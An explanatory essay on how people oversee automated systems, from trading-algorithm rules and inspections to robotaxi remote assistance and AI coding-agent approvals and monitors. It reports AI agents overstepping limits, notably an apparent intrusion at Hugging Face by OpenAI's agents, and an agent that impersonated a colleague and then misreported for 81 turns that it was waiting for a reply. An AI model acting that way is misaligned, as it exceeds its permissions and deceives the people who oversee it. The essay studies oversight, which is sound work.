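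Pausing a lender is also difficult because prices elsewhere keep moving. A borrower who cannot add collateral during a pause may face liquidation the moment it ends. Aave later added an optional grace period, which gives borrowers time to act before liquidations resume. In a market that never closes, someone has to decide to provide this time, which a nightly close would give everyone automatically.

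### Auctions that end before anyone can look

Advertising exchanges also run around the clock, and they leave even less time for a person to intervene. When someone opens a web page, the publisher's software can offer the advertising space to an exchange. The exchange sends a description of the page and the visitor to many potential buyers, whose programs often have about a tenth of a second to bid. The winner's advertisement appears as the page loads. Each space on the page may have its own auction.

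No one can approve these purchases one at a time, so advertisers choose a budget, a maximum bid and a list of websites to avoid in advance. Exchanges may also check an advertisement before it enters an auction. People can stop a campaign while it is running, but they usually see totals and samples rather than every page where the advertisement appears.

People do most of the checking after the advertisements have run. In 2023 the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, found that the average campaign in its study had run on 44,000 websites, and that about 15 per cent of the money went to sites that existed mainly to carry advertising. An advertiser who discovers this can block those sites next time and may be able to get some money back for fraudulent traffic. A late correction is often good enough because each advertisement costs so little.

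Reviewers still need records they can trace from start to finish. When the accountancy firm PwC examined British online advertising for the advertisers' association ISBA in 2020, it could match only 12 per cent of the advertisements in its data from advertiser to publisher. Even for those, it could not explain where 15 per cent of the advertisers' money had gone.

A refund cannot undo every harm. The description that an exchange sends to bidders can include the visitor's approximate location and device details, and the losing bidders receive it too. A reviewer who decides the next morning that the exchange should not have shared this information can stop it from doing so again, but cannot ensure that every company that received the information deletes it.

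## What do the rules require, and what do inspections find?

Advertisers can largely decide how closely to watch an automated auction. Firms that trade shares by algorithm have less choice, because regulators prescribe some of what their staff must be able to do and much of what their software must do on its own.

The EU sets out the detailed duties in technical standards under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets. RTS 6 covers firms that trade by algorithm, and RTS 7 covers exchanges and other trading venues. Britain kept versions of both when it left the EU.

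### Five seconds for the alert

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), commonly called RTS 6, requires a firm to monitor its algorithms in real time whenever it is sending orders. The trader in charge of an algorithm must watch it, and so must a risk control function that does not report to that trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of an event. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", and the firm needs a process for acting "as soon as possible".

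The rules therefore set a five-second limit for the software but no similar limit for the people. Knight Capital's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so a similar fault could produce about 7,500 trades before an alert was due. In May 2022, Citigroup's monitoring teams received prompt alerts but did not act on them in time.

A deadline for people to respond would be hard to write, because some faults are obvious and others take an hour to understand. A short deadline might also push staff to halt trading without looking into the cause. But without one, each firm decides for itself how quickly its staff must respond.

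RTS 6 requires a firm to test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. The firm also needs a kill switch that can "cancel immediately" any or all of its waiting orders at every venue. To use the switch selectively, staff must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client sent each order. Compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, need direct access to the switch or constant contact with someone who has it.

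The firm must also employ "a sufficient number of staff" who know its systems and strategies, and keep training them. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. Risk and compliance staff need enough authority to challenge the traders.

These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access. The separate risk function also helps when a trader has reasons to keep an algorithm running. RTS 6 does much less for self-control. It does not limit shift length or the number of algorithms or alerts one person may watch, so a firm could put one tired employee in charge of forty algorithms and argue that this was sufficient.

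### Orders that software must block

RTS 6 requires software to check each order's price, value and size before it leaves the firm. The software must also limit how many messages the firm sends to a market and count how often a strategy has run. After a set number of runs, it must disable the trading system until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a limit might have stopped Knight's router, whose own counter no longer worked.

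Under RTS 6, a firm may send an order that its software has blocked only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, issued stricter guidance in February 2026. ESMA (2026) distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which warn the trader. Under the guidance, traders should not be able to override a hard block on their own or avoid it by splitting the order. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that traders take an active step to continue, such as re-entering the order's details. Citigroup's trader, who dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click, might have noticed the mistake while retyping the order, but might also have repeated it.

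ESMA also expects firms to apply value or volume limits to a large order as a whole, as well as to the smaller orders an algorithm splits it into. Citigroup's London desk had no limit on the total value of a basket. ESMA describes the guidance as non-binding, but it indicates what inspectors are likely to look for.

RTS 7, or the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires trading venues to limit how quickly members can send orders and to take measures to minimise erroneous trades. Venues must publish their policies for preventing disorderly trading but can keep the exact settings of their volatility controls private. Keeping the settings private makes the controls harder to exploit, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the settings are sensible.

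Venues also need procedures for overriding volatility controls by hand, and plans to resume trading within about two hours of a disruption. The London Metal Exchange, which the FCA later fined, had no written policy for switching off its price bands. In Britain, the FCA has proposed moving the venue rules into its own handbook and adding guidance on outages, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*.

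### The American rules

The SEC's market access rule, 15c3-5, applies to brokers that send orders to US exchanges or let clients do so through them. The SEC adopted it in 2010 and based the Knight case on it. A broker's controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside appropriate price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so an important client cannot loosen them.

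This rule gives people a smaller role. Surveillance staff must receive "immediate post-trade execution reports". The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule sets no deadline for a person to respond and does not mention a kill switch.

Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) covers US exchanges, clearing houses, official price feeds and some other large trading systems. Once responsible staff have "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a reportable systems failure has occurred, the operator must begin to correct it. For a serious failure, the operator must also notify the SEC immediately and send a written notice within 24 hours.

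This deadline runs from when someone recognises the problem, so it could not have made NYSE's staff notice the missing auctions in January 2023 any sooner. But the SEC can penalise an exchange for the poor procedures that delayed the discovery.

| Rule | Who must comply | Duties of software | Duties of people | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6 | Trading firms | Block orders outside limits, stop repeated runs | Monitor algorithms, challenge traders, cancel waiting orders | Five seconds for alerts, "as soon as possible" for action |
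| RTS 7 | Trading venues | Limit the flow of orders, restrain volatile trading | Monitor the market, follow procedures for overriding controls | About two hours to resume after a disruption |
| Rule 15c3-5 | Brokers with market access | Reject orders outside limits | Receive trade reports, review and certify controls | Immediate reports, no limit for a response |
| Regulation SCI | Exchanges, clearing houses and others | Maintain capacity and backups | Recognise, correct and report failures | 24 hours for a written notice |

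### Does the AI Act cover trading algorithms?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer than the trading rules to a general definition of meaningful oversight. It requires designers to build high-risk AI systems that people can "effectively" oversee during use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

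Article 14 does not currently apply to trading algorithms. ESMA states that AI-based algorithmic trading is not a high-risk use under the Act, although the list of high-risk uses can be reviewed every year. In finance, the list includes credit scoring and risk assessment for life and health insurance, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. An AI trading system that deals directly with the public may still have to tell people that it is AI, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*.

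The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect, even for listed uses. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Article 14 also requires designers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, because training people to recognise their own over-reliance has had mixed results.

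For now, AI trading falls under RTS 6, which doesn't mention AI. Compliance staff must understand algorithms, and ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. CMS points out that many AI tools may not be explainable. FMSB, the industry body, instead advises firms to focus on checking outputs. ESMA requires a firm to explain "adequately" how AI affects its algorithms' decisions, which leaves room for either approach.

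### When adding a person avoids a rule

The other general duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Where a contract or consent permits the decision, the person can still ask a human to intervene.

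Most trades between firms involve no decision about an individual, so Article 22 does not apply to them. The crypto exchange's automatic sale of Ana's position is a harder case, because she lost most or all of her deposit. Even if Article 22 applied, her contract might permit the sale. She could then ask for a person to review it, but only after the sale.

The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a person to a process. Baum and Laux note that many readers take the article to require someone in the loop. Someone who approves loan refusals without reading them could satisfy that reading. Baum and Laux interpret Article 14 as requiring an overseer on the loop.

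Guidance from European data protection authorities requires the person reviewing a decision to have the authority and competence to change it, and a token gesture does not count as human involvement. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A lender that relies heavily on the score therefore can't assume that a clerk's approval takes the process outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

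Trading rules allow less room for this. MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading refers to "limited or no human intervention", but ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if software sets the timing, price or quantity of an order, even if a person authorises it. A firm therefore cannot claim that its trading is not algorithmic because a trader approves every order, and it cannot replace its automatic blocks with that approval.

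### What the FCA found at ten firms

RTS 6 requires firms to assess their own systems and compliance every year. The risk function writes a report, internal audit checks it, and senior managers approve it. Firms must also test their systems at twice their highest message and trading volumes from the previous six months.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, published in August 2025, examined these assessments at ten small, medium and large firms that trade with their own money. The FCA also requested data and met the firms.

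All ten firms had adequate automatic controls on orders before they reached the market. Many of the controls were on internal servers, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Self-assessments had also improved since a similar review in 2018.

The weaknesses mostly concerned people and records. At some firms, compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge traders effectively, and some knew little about the controls on orders. Other firms had outdated policies or had not clearly recorded who was responsible for a control. Some lists of algorithms omitted the people approved to operate them. If the records don't show who can change a limit or run an algorithm, staff lose time finding out during a failure.

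Some firms tested their algorithms in only a narrow range of simulated markets. Others concentrated on testing whether an algorithm worked and relied mainly on surveillance after trading to detect misconduct. Firms that bought algorithms from outside suppliers sometimes did not understand well how the suppliers had developed them. At some firms, a few surveillance staff had to examine many alerts about possible market abuse.

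The FCA also described good practice. Many firms kept detailed lists of their algorithms that recorded each one's intended behaviour, owner and approved operators. Such a list would help night traders who watch algorithms that someone else wrote. Firms tried new algorithms with small live trades and watched the results closely. Many reviewed an old algorithm as thoroughly as a new one before using it in another market. Some added recent market shocks to their tests, and others reopened a random sample of closed alerts to check that staff had handled them properly.

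The FCA uses words such as "some", "many" and "most", so its report does not show how many of the ten firms had each weakness. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA said it had asked two of the ten firms for attestations, which are formal commitments by senior staff, to make sure the firms made progress. It had not sent firms any further data requests since completing the review.

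### A European check on blocked orders

ESMA's recent work covers a narrower subject across more countries. In January 2024, ESMA (2024) and the national regulators began to examine how EU firms use automatic controls on orders. They were responding to the flash crash of May 2022, which began with a mistaken order by Citigroup. Regulators had already sent questionnaires to a sample of firms.

ESMA had completed its common supervisory action on pre-trade controls by July 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had included the controls in their trading and risk management, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". "Most" does not show how many firms fell short or by how much. ESMA responded with the February 2026 guidance on hard and soft blocks.

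The FCA and ESMA agree that the automatic controls generally exist, though ESMA is less positive about their quality. Neither regulator reports how long staff took to respond to an alert or what happened when a fault occurred without warning.

A compliant firm has limits in its software, people assigned to important tasks and a way to stop its algorithms. Compliance is useful evidence of oversight, because an overseer who can't stop the algorithms can do little. But the person monitoring them at a compliant firm may still not recognise a fault at four in the morning.

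### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) criticises oversight rules more strongly. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. According to Sterz and colleagues, some restricted decisions made entirely by machines, while others stressed the need for human discretion.

Green argues that these policies assume people can judge a machine's advice, but the evidence suggests they often cannot. People may follow bad advice or reject good advice, so adding an official to check a flawed algorithm may not improve an agency's decisions. But the official's presence makes the algorithm seem safer, which can help the agency justify using it. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the agency and the algorithm's supplier can blame the official for not catching it.

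Green's argument applies less to the automatic parts of the trading rules than to monitoring. A price limit works without anyone watching, and neither RTS 6 nor the US market access rule depends on a person being able to inspect each order. But RTS 6 does depend on compliance staff being able to challenge traders, and at some of the firms the FCA visited, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to do this well.

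Sterz and colleagues think the better response is to work out what makes an overseer effective and design the job accordingly. Their proposal answers the claim that oversight cannot work, but not Green's complaint about rules written on the assumption that it will.

### Measuring the people on duty

One reply to Green is to measure how well overseers perform. An exchange could show simulated faults on its monitoring screens without warning staff, and count how many they catch in time to intervene. It would also need to count false alarms, because an overseer who halted the market at every irregularity would catch every fault.

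Such a test needs many planted faults. Suppose an exchange wants to be 95 per cent confident that its night desk catches at least nine in ten. If the faults are independent, the desk must catch 29 in a row, since a desk that catches exactly nine in ten would have less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If the desk misses one, it must catch 45 others for the exchange to be as confident. At one planted fault a week, 29 faults would take nearly seven months.

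The results would probably be too favourable, because staff who see a planted fault every week are likely to be more alert than staff who see a real one every few years. Like a drill, the test also can't cover faults that nobody has thought of. It would still reveal more about the night desk than a signed self-assessment could.

Green proposes requiring evidence before deployment. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show that its proposed form of human oversight works, and submit both claims to public review. If it could not show that officials catch the algorithm's errors, it would have to justify the algorithm without relying on human oversight.

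This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system, which seems fair when other people bear the risk. But it delays deployment, and the existing process may be worse than the new one. A trial before deployment also tests people while the system is new and they are paying attention. To account for automation complacency, an organisation would need to repeat the test after months of normal operation, including on the night shift.

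## Does the same pattern hold for driverless vehicles and AI agents?

Driverless metros, like exchanges, are automated systems that people watch without operating, and they are among the oldest. Railway engineers grade automation from 0 to 4. At grade 4, a train starts, stops, opens its doors and handles many faults with no staff on board. Lille has run a metro this way since 1983, and Paris has run Line 14 this way since 1998.

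### A train that can wait

Staff in a metro's control room watch the trains' positions, the power supply and the camera feeds. They hold trains back or add extra ones, speak to passengers over the intercom, and cut the power if someone is on the track. Other staff move around the stations and trains, where they help passengers, free jammed doors, and can often drive a failed train by hand.

These people rarely have to react within a second. If a train loses contact with the signalling system, its brakes come on automatically, and the signalling keeps the next train at a safe distance. The automatic stop lengthens the intervention window. Waiting delays the passengers but usually doesn't put them in more danger, so a controller can spend ten minutes finding the fault and sending someone.

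A market position, by contrast, can keep losing money after the system stops. Suppose a firm stops a faulty algorithm that has already bought $500 million of shares. If the price falls by 1 per cent while staff spend ten minutes investigating, the firm loses another $5 million.

Stopping is not always safe for a train either. A burning train should normally continue to the next station, where people can get out, and passengers stuck in a hot tunnel may force the doors and walk along the track. Switching to manual control can also be dangerous. In May 2021, on a driverless line in Kuala Lumpur, an empty train under manual control hit an automatic train carrying 213 people. The collision injured more than 200 people, and Malaysian investigators found that the driver of the empty train had set off in the wrong direction.

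### Who helps a robotaxi?

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, can also stop and request help, but if it stops in a traffic lane, it may block an ambulance. Even pulling over can do harm. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless cars, employs remote assistants who respond to requests from its cars. An assistant can tell a car whether a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. According to Waymo, assistants do not steer or brake, and the car can reject their suggestions. The car also handles emergencies itself, because a collision would happen before an assistant could understand the situation.

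In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Cruise had reported one for every 15 to 20 vehicles in 2023. Waymo's higher number of vehicles per assistant could mean that its cars need less help or that its assistants are busier, and it doesn't measure the quality of their answers. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant a query about whether the bus's warning signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, according to US accident investigators, and the car drove past the bus.

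An average ratio also does not show what happens when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant that it was safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a backlog of requests built up, and some cars waited in the road and made the congestion worse. The company suspended its service that evening.

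By a rough calculation, 70 assistants who spend 30 seconds on each question can answer 8,400 an hour, more than enough for 3,000 cars that each ask once an hour. But if 1,000 cars in one city each ask nine times an hour during a power outage, those cars alone send 9,000 questions an hour, and the queue grows until the power returns.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Like Citigroup after its mistaken order, Waymo relied less on people for a decision they could not make quickly enough.

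### How long do AI agents run alone?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a long task by itself. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a file editor or a web browser, looks at the result and repeats.

People have kept close control over most agents in ordinary business use. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the builders of 86 systems in full or trial use and found that 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams deliberately accepted less capable agents because they were easier to control. The researchers ran the survey from July to October 2025 and recruited largely through their own networks and events, so the figure may not describe agents in general or those in use now. The number of steps is also a poor measure of risk, because one step can delete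 a database.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest one in a thousand stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls (single actions by an agent) from customers who build their own agents on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share fell from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for complex ones, so people were involved least often in the work that was hardest to check. But Claude classified the calls without information on whether someone reviewed the work later or whether the person involved had read anything.

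Two more recent figures come from the laboratories' own reports and have not been independently checked. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that over half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, where people may have intervened too late or not at all. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once. If each needed a person to make one three-minute decision an hour, this would occupy 1,500 people full time.

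Nobody can follow that many agents live, and finding out afterwards what they did takes time too. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion had ended a week earlier.

### Approving more, interrupting more

The AI agent Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each action, unless the user switched the requests off. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, or stretches of work, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

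Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, users move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience.

The figures are consistent with this reading but don't show that the new form of supervision works. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually keen, and may have behaved differently from the start. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent were made because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

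*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions, also found that users were active, interrupting Claude Code or objecting to its work after about half of their prompts. Users interrupted the agent more often (3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns) than it asked them questions (about 3 per cent), whereas Anthropic found that the agent paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. If the *SWE-chat* figures are typical, people cannot rely on the agent to ask them when it is unsure.

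Objecting to finished code is also different from preventing a harmful action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. For example, an agent could send a password file to a stranger and still deliver clean code.

The requests for approval often give users little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative. A request to run an installation script, for example, shows the script's name but not the commands inside it, which could delete anything.

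### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the clearest test of these approvals. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

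Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A separate program that judges each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| Who would have stopped the command | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automated check | 137 |
| The automated check only | 800 |
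| The tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The table also shows that the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so adding them as a second safeguard would have raised the share stopped from 89 to 89.6 per cent.

Professionals may do better on their own work, since the testers used an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the study to justify making the automated check the default for many users in August 2026. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests wear people out, but notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

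Anthropic also has evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own settings, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

Users approved 97 per cent of requests for single actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they seem to consider plans more carefully. A plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and concerns what the user wants, while a request to approve one command interrupts the user to ask about a detail. An organisation with little human attention available would probably get more from using it at the planning stage. The automated check hands decisions back to the user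 after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so those requests are rare and made for a reason.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, takes a more pessimistic view of the same habits. It argues that agents need supervision while they work, because nobody can test every possible sequence of actions beforehand and a review of the finished output misses many errors. But the supervisor is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done. Plans, tool calls and explanations arrive faster than she can read them, so she begins to approve them without looking.

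Mitchell and her co-authors then apply Bainbridge's point about unused skills to agents. People lose skills when they supervise an agent instead of doing the work themselves, and Mitchell and her co-authors add that beginners may never acquire those skills.

They also suspect that the damage is self-reinforcing. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve without checking, which would make the next version harder to supervise.

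They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They also argue that better explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because tired people don't read explanations closely and a fluent one can increase misplaced trust.

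The evidence is strongest for the early part of this argument. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment shows attention fading within a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change over months among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) from AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest.

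Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. The proposed changes did not get smaller either, so easier work does not seem to explain the trend. But Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and if the agents improved, approving more and commenting less would be sensible.

Neither study tests whether people lose skills. A tired tester may recover after a break, but a programmer who has forgotten how to find a fault needs months of practice. The training loop is plausible but still a hypothesis, because Mitchell and her co-authors report no system that became harder to supervise in this way.

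Anthropic's interruption figures, the best evidence on the other side, suggest that experienced users still watch at least some of the time. The two views are compatible because they concern different failures. A user who watches an agent rewrite the wrong part of a program for ten minutes can interrupt it and lose little, but she can't interrupt a command that deletes a folder in half a second. When people stop approving individual actions, they keep some control over slow mistakes and leave fast ones to software.

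Mistakes that unfold slowly can still be hard to see. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents back to the original error. The median error occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median gap between error and visible failure was 67 per cent of the run's length.

In 72 per cent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent that needed to ask a colleague a question renamed its account to the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A person reading the log could have stopped the agent early. However, an AI model annotated the runs, and the decisive line is easier to spot when the reader already knows that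 the run failed.

### Real approval and routine approval

Careful and careless approvals leave the same click, so whether a person's approval means anything has to be judged from how she behaves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest similar behavioral signs.

| Sign | What suggests routine approval | What else could explain it |
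|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Complicated requests take no longer than simple ones | The reviewer knows the work very well |
| Edits | The reviewer stops changing what the agent proposes | The proposals have improved |
| Refusals | Refusals become rarer over a shift | Later requests are less risky |
| Questions | The reviewer asks for nothing more when the stakes rise | The request already contains the answer |
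| Planted errors | The reviewer approves something the tester knows to be wrong | The error was too obscure to catch |

Records of time can overstate how long people spend reviewing. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between a proposed change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while reviewers wrote fewer comments. The changes probably spent most of that time waiting in a queue. A useful record would start when the reviewer opens the request, though it would still include any time she left it open while doing something else.

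A low refusal rate is also weak evidence of careless review by itself. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent. The 97 per cent approval rate in Claude Code is therefore consistent with careful users, but the planted command shows that many people were not reading.

Planting errors is the most direct test, as simulating faults would be for an exchange's night desk. Hsu and colleagues propose using harmless but clearly wrong actions and intercepting them before they take effect. If a reviewer misses one, the organisation could give her a break or move her to other work. Using the results to rate employees would be riskier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that fast approvals count against her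 can wait 20 seconds and then approve without checking.

Hsu and colleagues grade agents by autonomy, and at one grade a person approves every important action. They would move the agent up a grade if the records showed that approvals were consistently reflexive. The higher grade is for agents that handle the whole task and ask for help when they are unsure. The software's settings would stay the same, but the bank could no longer count the approvals as a safeguard.

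### Fixed rules and open-ended tasks

Automated checks on agents resemble an exchange's controls on orders, since both can block an action before it does harm. An order has only a few parts, so an exchange knows exactly what a price band will stop. But an agent's command may be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another, so the check has to interpret each command in context, and it can fail in ways that nobody can list beforehand.

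People who watch a trading algorithm also have a better idea of what is normal than people who supervise an AI agent, because the algorithm does much the same job every day. An agent may repair a program in the morning and book travel in the afternoon, so its supervisor has to understand each task well enough to recognize a sensible step.

Exchanges can also undo mistakes more easily, because their members have accepted rules that let officials cancel trades, whereas nobody can recall an email that an agent has sent to a customer. Anthropic classed only 0.8 per cent of the actions it examined as irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in a million. Returning the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

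Whether anyone can halt all the agents depends on who owns them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents that one organisation controls, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. An exchange is closest to the second kind, because its members compete but one operator can stop the market. A company can also stop all its own agents. On the open internet, a company can withdraw its own agent, but nobody can pause all the others while people find out what went wrong.

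Unlike a market position, many agents can wait. About two-thirds of the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and some of the teams they interviewed ran theirs in hourly or overnight batches. An agent preparing an insurance form can stop at midnight and wait for the office to open without losing anything. In this respect it is more like a metro train than a trading algorithm. An agent loses this advantage if it trades, or if it stops halfway through moving a company's records between databases.

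Hsu and colleagues borrow another idea from automated driving, where engineers approve a vehicle only for stated conditions, such as types of road and weather. They propose approving a bank's agent for a stated task, with lists of permitted and forbidden actions, and testing that it stops when it leaves those limits. They argue that an agent that acts without live approval but has a well-tested way of stopping safely may be less dangerous than one that depends on an inattentive person. This seems right for narrow jobs such as blocking suspicious card payments, where the limits are nearly as clear as an exchange's.

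Tight limits are harder to write for a general assistant, since people use it for tasks that nobody listed in advance. Willison proposes restricting what such an agent can access instead of predicting what it will do. An agent that has no access to customer records cannot leak them, even if its user approves every request without reading it.
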